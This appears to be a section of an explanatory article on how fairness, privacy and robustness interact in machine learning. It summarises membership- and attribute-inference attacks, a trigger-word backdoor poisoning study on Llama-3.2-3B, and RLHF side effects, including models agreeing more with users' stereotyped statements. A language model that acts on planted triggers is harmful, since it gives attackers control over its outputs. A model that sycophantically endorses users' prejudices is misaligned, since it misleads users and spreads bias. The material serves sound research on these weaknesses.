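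Privacy is the closest comparison for robustness, because researchers measure both by attacking the model. In the usual test, an attacker sees a record and the model's output for it, then guesses whether the record was in the training data. Half of the records were, so a 50% success rate is no better than chance. Attackers can do better because models tend to make more confident predictions on records from their training data.

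Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that fairness can make the attacker's job easier. They made an artificial dataset of 2,500 records and trained neural networks on half of it, with and without an equalized odds requirement. The smallest combination of group and label had only about 25 training records. For that subgroup, they found:

| | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack success |
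|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% |
| Constraint during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% |
| Adjustment after training | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% |

The constrained network became 28 points more accurate on the subgroup's training records but only 10 points more accurate on new ones. It met the requirement largely by memorising the records of those 25 or so people, which made them easier to identify.

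The adjustment after training improved privacy instead. It achieved equality mainly by lowering the network's training accuracy on the other group's members with the same label, from 85.6% to 48.4%. This left less memorisation for an attacker to exploit, and attack success fell in all four subgroups.

The pattern also appeared in real data when Chang and Shokri trained decision trees on law school records, with race as the group. In the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, which made up 2.7% of the data, the fairness constraint raised training accuracy from 43.4% to 54.3% but raised accuracy on new students by only 1 point. Attack success in that subgroup rose from 71.1% to 81.8%, while in the largest subgroup it stayed near 51%.

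Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, explain why small groups are so exposed. They calculated how much a person's own score changes when that person's record is in the training data. If the model's behaviour towards a group depends mostly on that group's own records, then

change in score ≈ (1/n_g) · ∇s · H_g⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here n_g is the number of records in the group, ∇ℓ is how strongly the record pulls on the model's parameters, H_g is the average curvature of the group's loss, and ∇s is how strongly the parameters affect the score. All else being equal, a record from the bank's group B, which has 200 applicants, leaves a trace four times as large as a record from group A, which has 800. As a group gets smaller, the harm an attacker can do to demographic parity by poisoning it grows in much the same way.

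A fairness intervention can increase or reduce this trace. If the bank gives group B's records more weight, each record influences the model more, which helps the attacker. But the model may also fit group B better, and a record that the model already gets right changes the parameters less.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on an artificial dataset and ten versions of six real ones, using decision trees, random forests and neural networks. The models consistently leaked more about small subgroups than about large ones, but the fairness methods didn't consistently make this worse. The type of constraint that Chang and Shokri had used even reduced leakage for some subgroups. Differentially private training reliably reduced leakage, but accuracy for some small subgroups fell to roughly the level of guessing.

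### An attacker who has seen both models

The most encouraging results for fairness and privacy come from neural networks that classify photographs. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise smiles or race from faces, using nine training photographs of one gender for every one of the other. Their main fairness intervention was to train the network on blends of examples from the two groups. They then tried to infer whether a photograph was in the training data (membership inference) and the gender of the person in it (attribute inference).

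With existing attacks, the fair networks leaked less. But Tian and colleagues also designed an attack that compares the fair network's output with that of the original, unfair one:

| Attack success | Unfair network | Fair network | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, membership | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| CelebA, attribute | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| UTKFace, membership | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
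| UTKFace, attribute | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| FairFace, membership | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| FairFace, attribute | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

The comparison works because a fairness intervention tends to lower the scores of majority-group members in the training data and raise those of minority-group members in it, while the scores of people outside the training data change more randomly. Suppose the fair network gives two photographs a score of 80%. An attacker who sees only that network can't tell them apart. But if the old network gave the first 95% and the second 81%, the first photograph's large drop suggests that it shows a majority-group member and was in the training data.

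Such an attacker is plausible, because anyone who saved the outputs of an online service before its developer corrected a bias would have the necessary data. In inferring membership, the combined attack did only slightly better than an ordinary attack on the unfair network, so it roughly cancelled out the intervention's privacy benefit. In inferring gender, the attacker became far more successful than before the intervention on two of the three datasets.

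It's less clear how much of this is due to fairness. The new attacker can examine two networks instead of one, and any update to a model might reveal something about its training data. But Tian and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the two networks differed more in fairness, which suggests that the intervention itself matters. A developer can block the attack by never releasing the unfair version. Differentially private training also weakened the attack but reduced accuracy.

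An average can hide what happens to a small group, which may explain why the results for ordinary attacks seem to conflict with the earlier finding of greater leakage. In another set of Chang and Shokri's runs, an attacker who used the same cut-off for everyone succeeded 52.9% of the time on the smallest subgroup without the fairness constraint and 60.8% with it. Averaged over all four subgroups, weighted by size, the same attacker's success rose only from 51.3% to 51.6%. With a separate cut-off for each subgroup, success on the smallest one rose from 61.8% to 69.2%. Whether a fairness intervention protects privacy therefore depends on whom the attacker targets and what else the attacker can see.

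### Private training and planted triggers

Language models show the same dependence on the attacker. Waheed and colleagues tested whether differentially private training, which is meant to protect privacy, also protects a model from poisoning. They adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The attacker inserted a meaningless trigger word into some of the 67,349 training examples and gave them all the same label, so that the model would learn to give that label whenever it saw the word. The attack succeeded on these shares of test inputs containing the trigger:

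| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Private training, looser setting | Private training, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training stopped the attack almost completely when the attacker had 67 examples, but did not stop it at all when the attacker had 3,367. It limits the influence of each example separately, so it can't stop thousands of examples that all push the model in the same direction. The looser privacy setting lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2 points, and the strict one lowered it by 5 to 8.

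An experiment with only one of these amounts of poison would have been misleading. Earlier studies disagreed, and Duddu and colleagues had listed poisoning among the risks that private training can make worse, depending on its settings. The protection may also reduce fairness, because a limit that suppresses 67 poisoned examples would probably also make it harder for the model to learn from 67 honest examples of a rare group.

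### What preference training does to other properties

Developers usually train language models on human preferences to make them more helpful and less harmful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether this also improves other properties. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

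The training data came from a public set of conversations collected by Anthropic, in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. It then went through one of two kinds of preference training: PPO, which rewards answers that a separate model rates highly, or DPO, which learns from the pairs of answers directly. Li and colleagues tested the models before, between and after these stages:

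| Property | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 983 descriptions of wrong acts; the share that the model fails to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 stereotyped statements; the share that the model agrees with | From below 40% to above 80% |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions; the share that the model gets right | 25% lower on average |
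| Privacy | 1,800 attempts to extract information that a user asked the model to keep secret | 12% more leakage on average |
| Toxicity | About 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke offensive text | No clear change |

Only ethics clearly improved. Li and colleagues suggest that the seemingly alarming result for stereotypes arose because training on helpful answers makes a model more inclined to agree with users. If so, the models may not have become more prejudiced, but agreeing with a user's prejudices is still a problem.

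The same tendency to agree could explain the improvement in ethics. The researchers asked whether each act was against human morality, and the right answer was always yes. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on ethics and the worst possible score on stereotypes. Because the test included no harmless acts, it can't distinguish better moral judgement from a habit of agreeing.

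The content of the training data mattered too. Of the preferred answers, 5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Toxicity rose slightly when the models imitated the preferred answers, then fell when they learned from comparing preferred and rejected answers. Nobody had chosen the data to reward truthfulness or privacy, so the losses don't prove that these properties conflict with helpfulness in general, and a different dataset might have improved both.

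These models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends but didn't test any. They repeated the toxicity and stereotype tests with instructions that encouraged offensive output and saw the same trends, but they didn't measure robustness to attack as a separate property.

Other kinds of training can have side effects. Cresswell cites one study in which fine-tuning a language model on a specific topic weakened its existing safeguards. In another, training meant to reduce false statements made a model worse at declining to answer when it should.

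### Better models and better interventions

Comparing finished models from different developers could hide such side effects, just as it can mislead about fairness and robustness. Here are three imaginary models before and after safety training, with scores out of 100:

| | Truthfulness | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 → 35 | 30 → 50 |
| Medium model | 55 → 50 | 45 → 65 |
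| Large model | 70 → 65 | 60 → 80 |

Among the finished models, the more truthful ones are also harder to manipulate. But safety training lowered every model's truthfulness by 5 points. A developer who relied on the comparison between models would wrongly expect safety training to improve truthfulness.

The two properties could also look opposed across models even if training improves both, for example if a developer gives its most capable models the least safety training. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by testing the same models at each stage of training. This also let them trace most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes to the first stage, before PPO or DPO.
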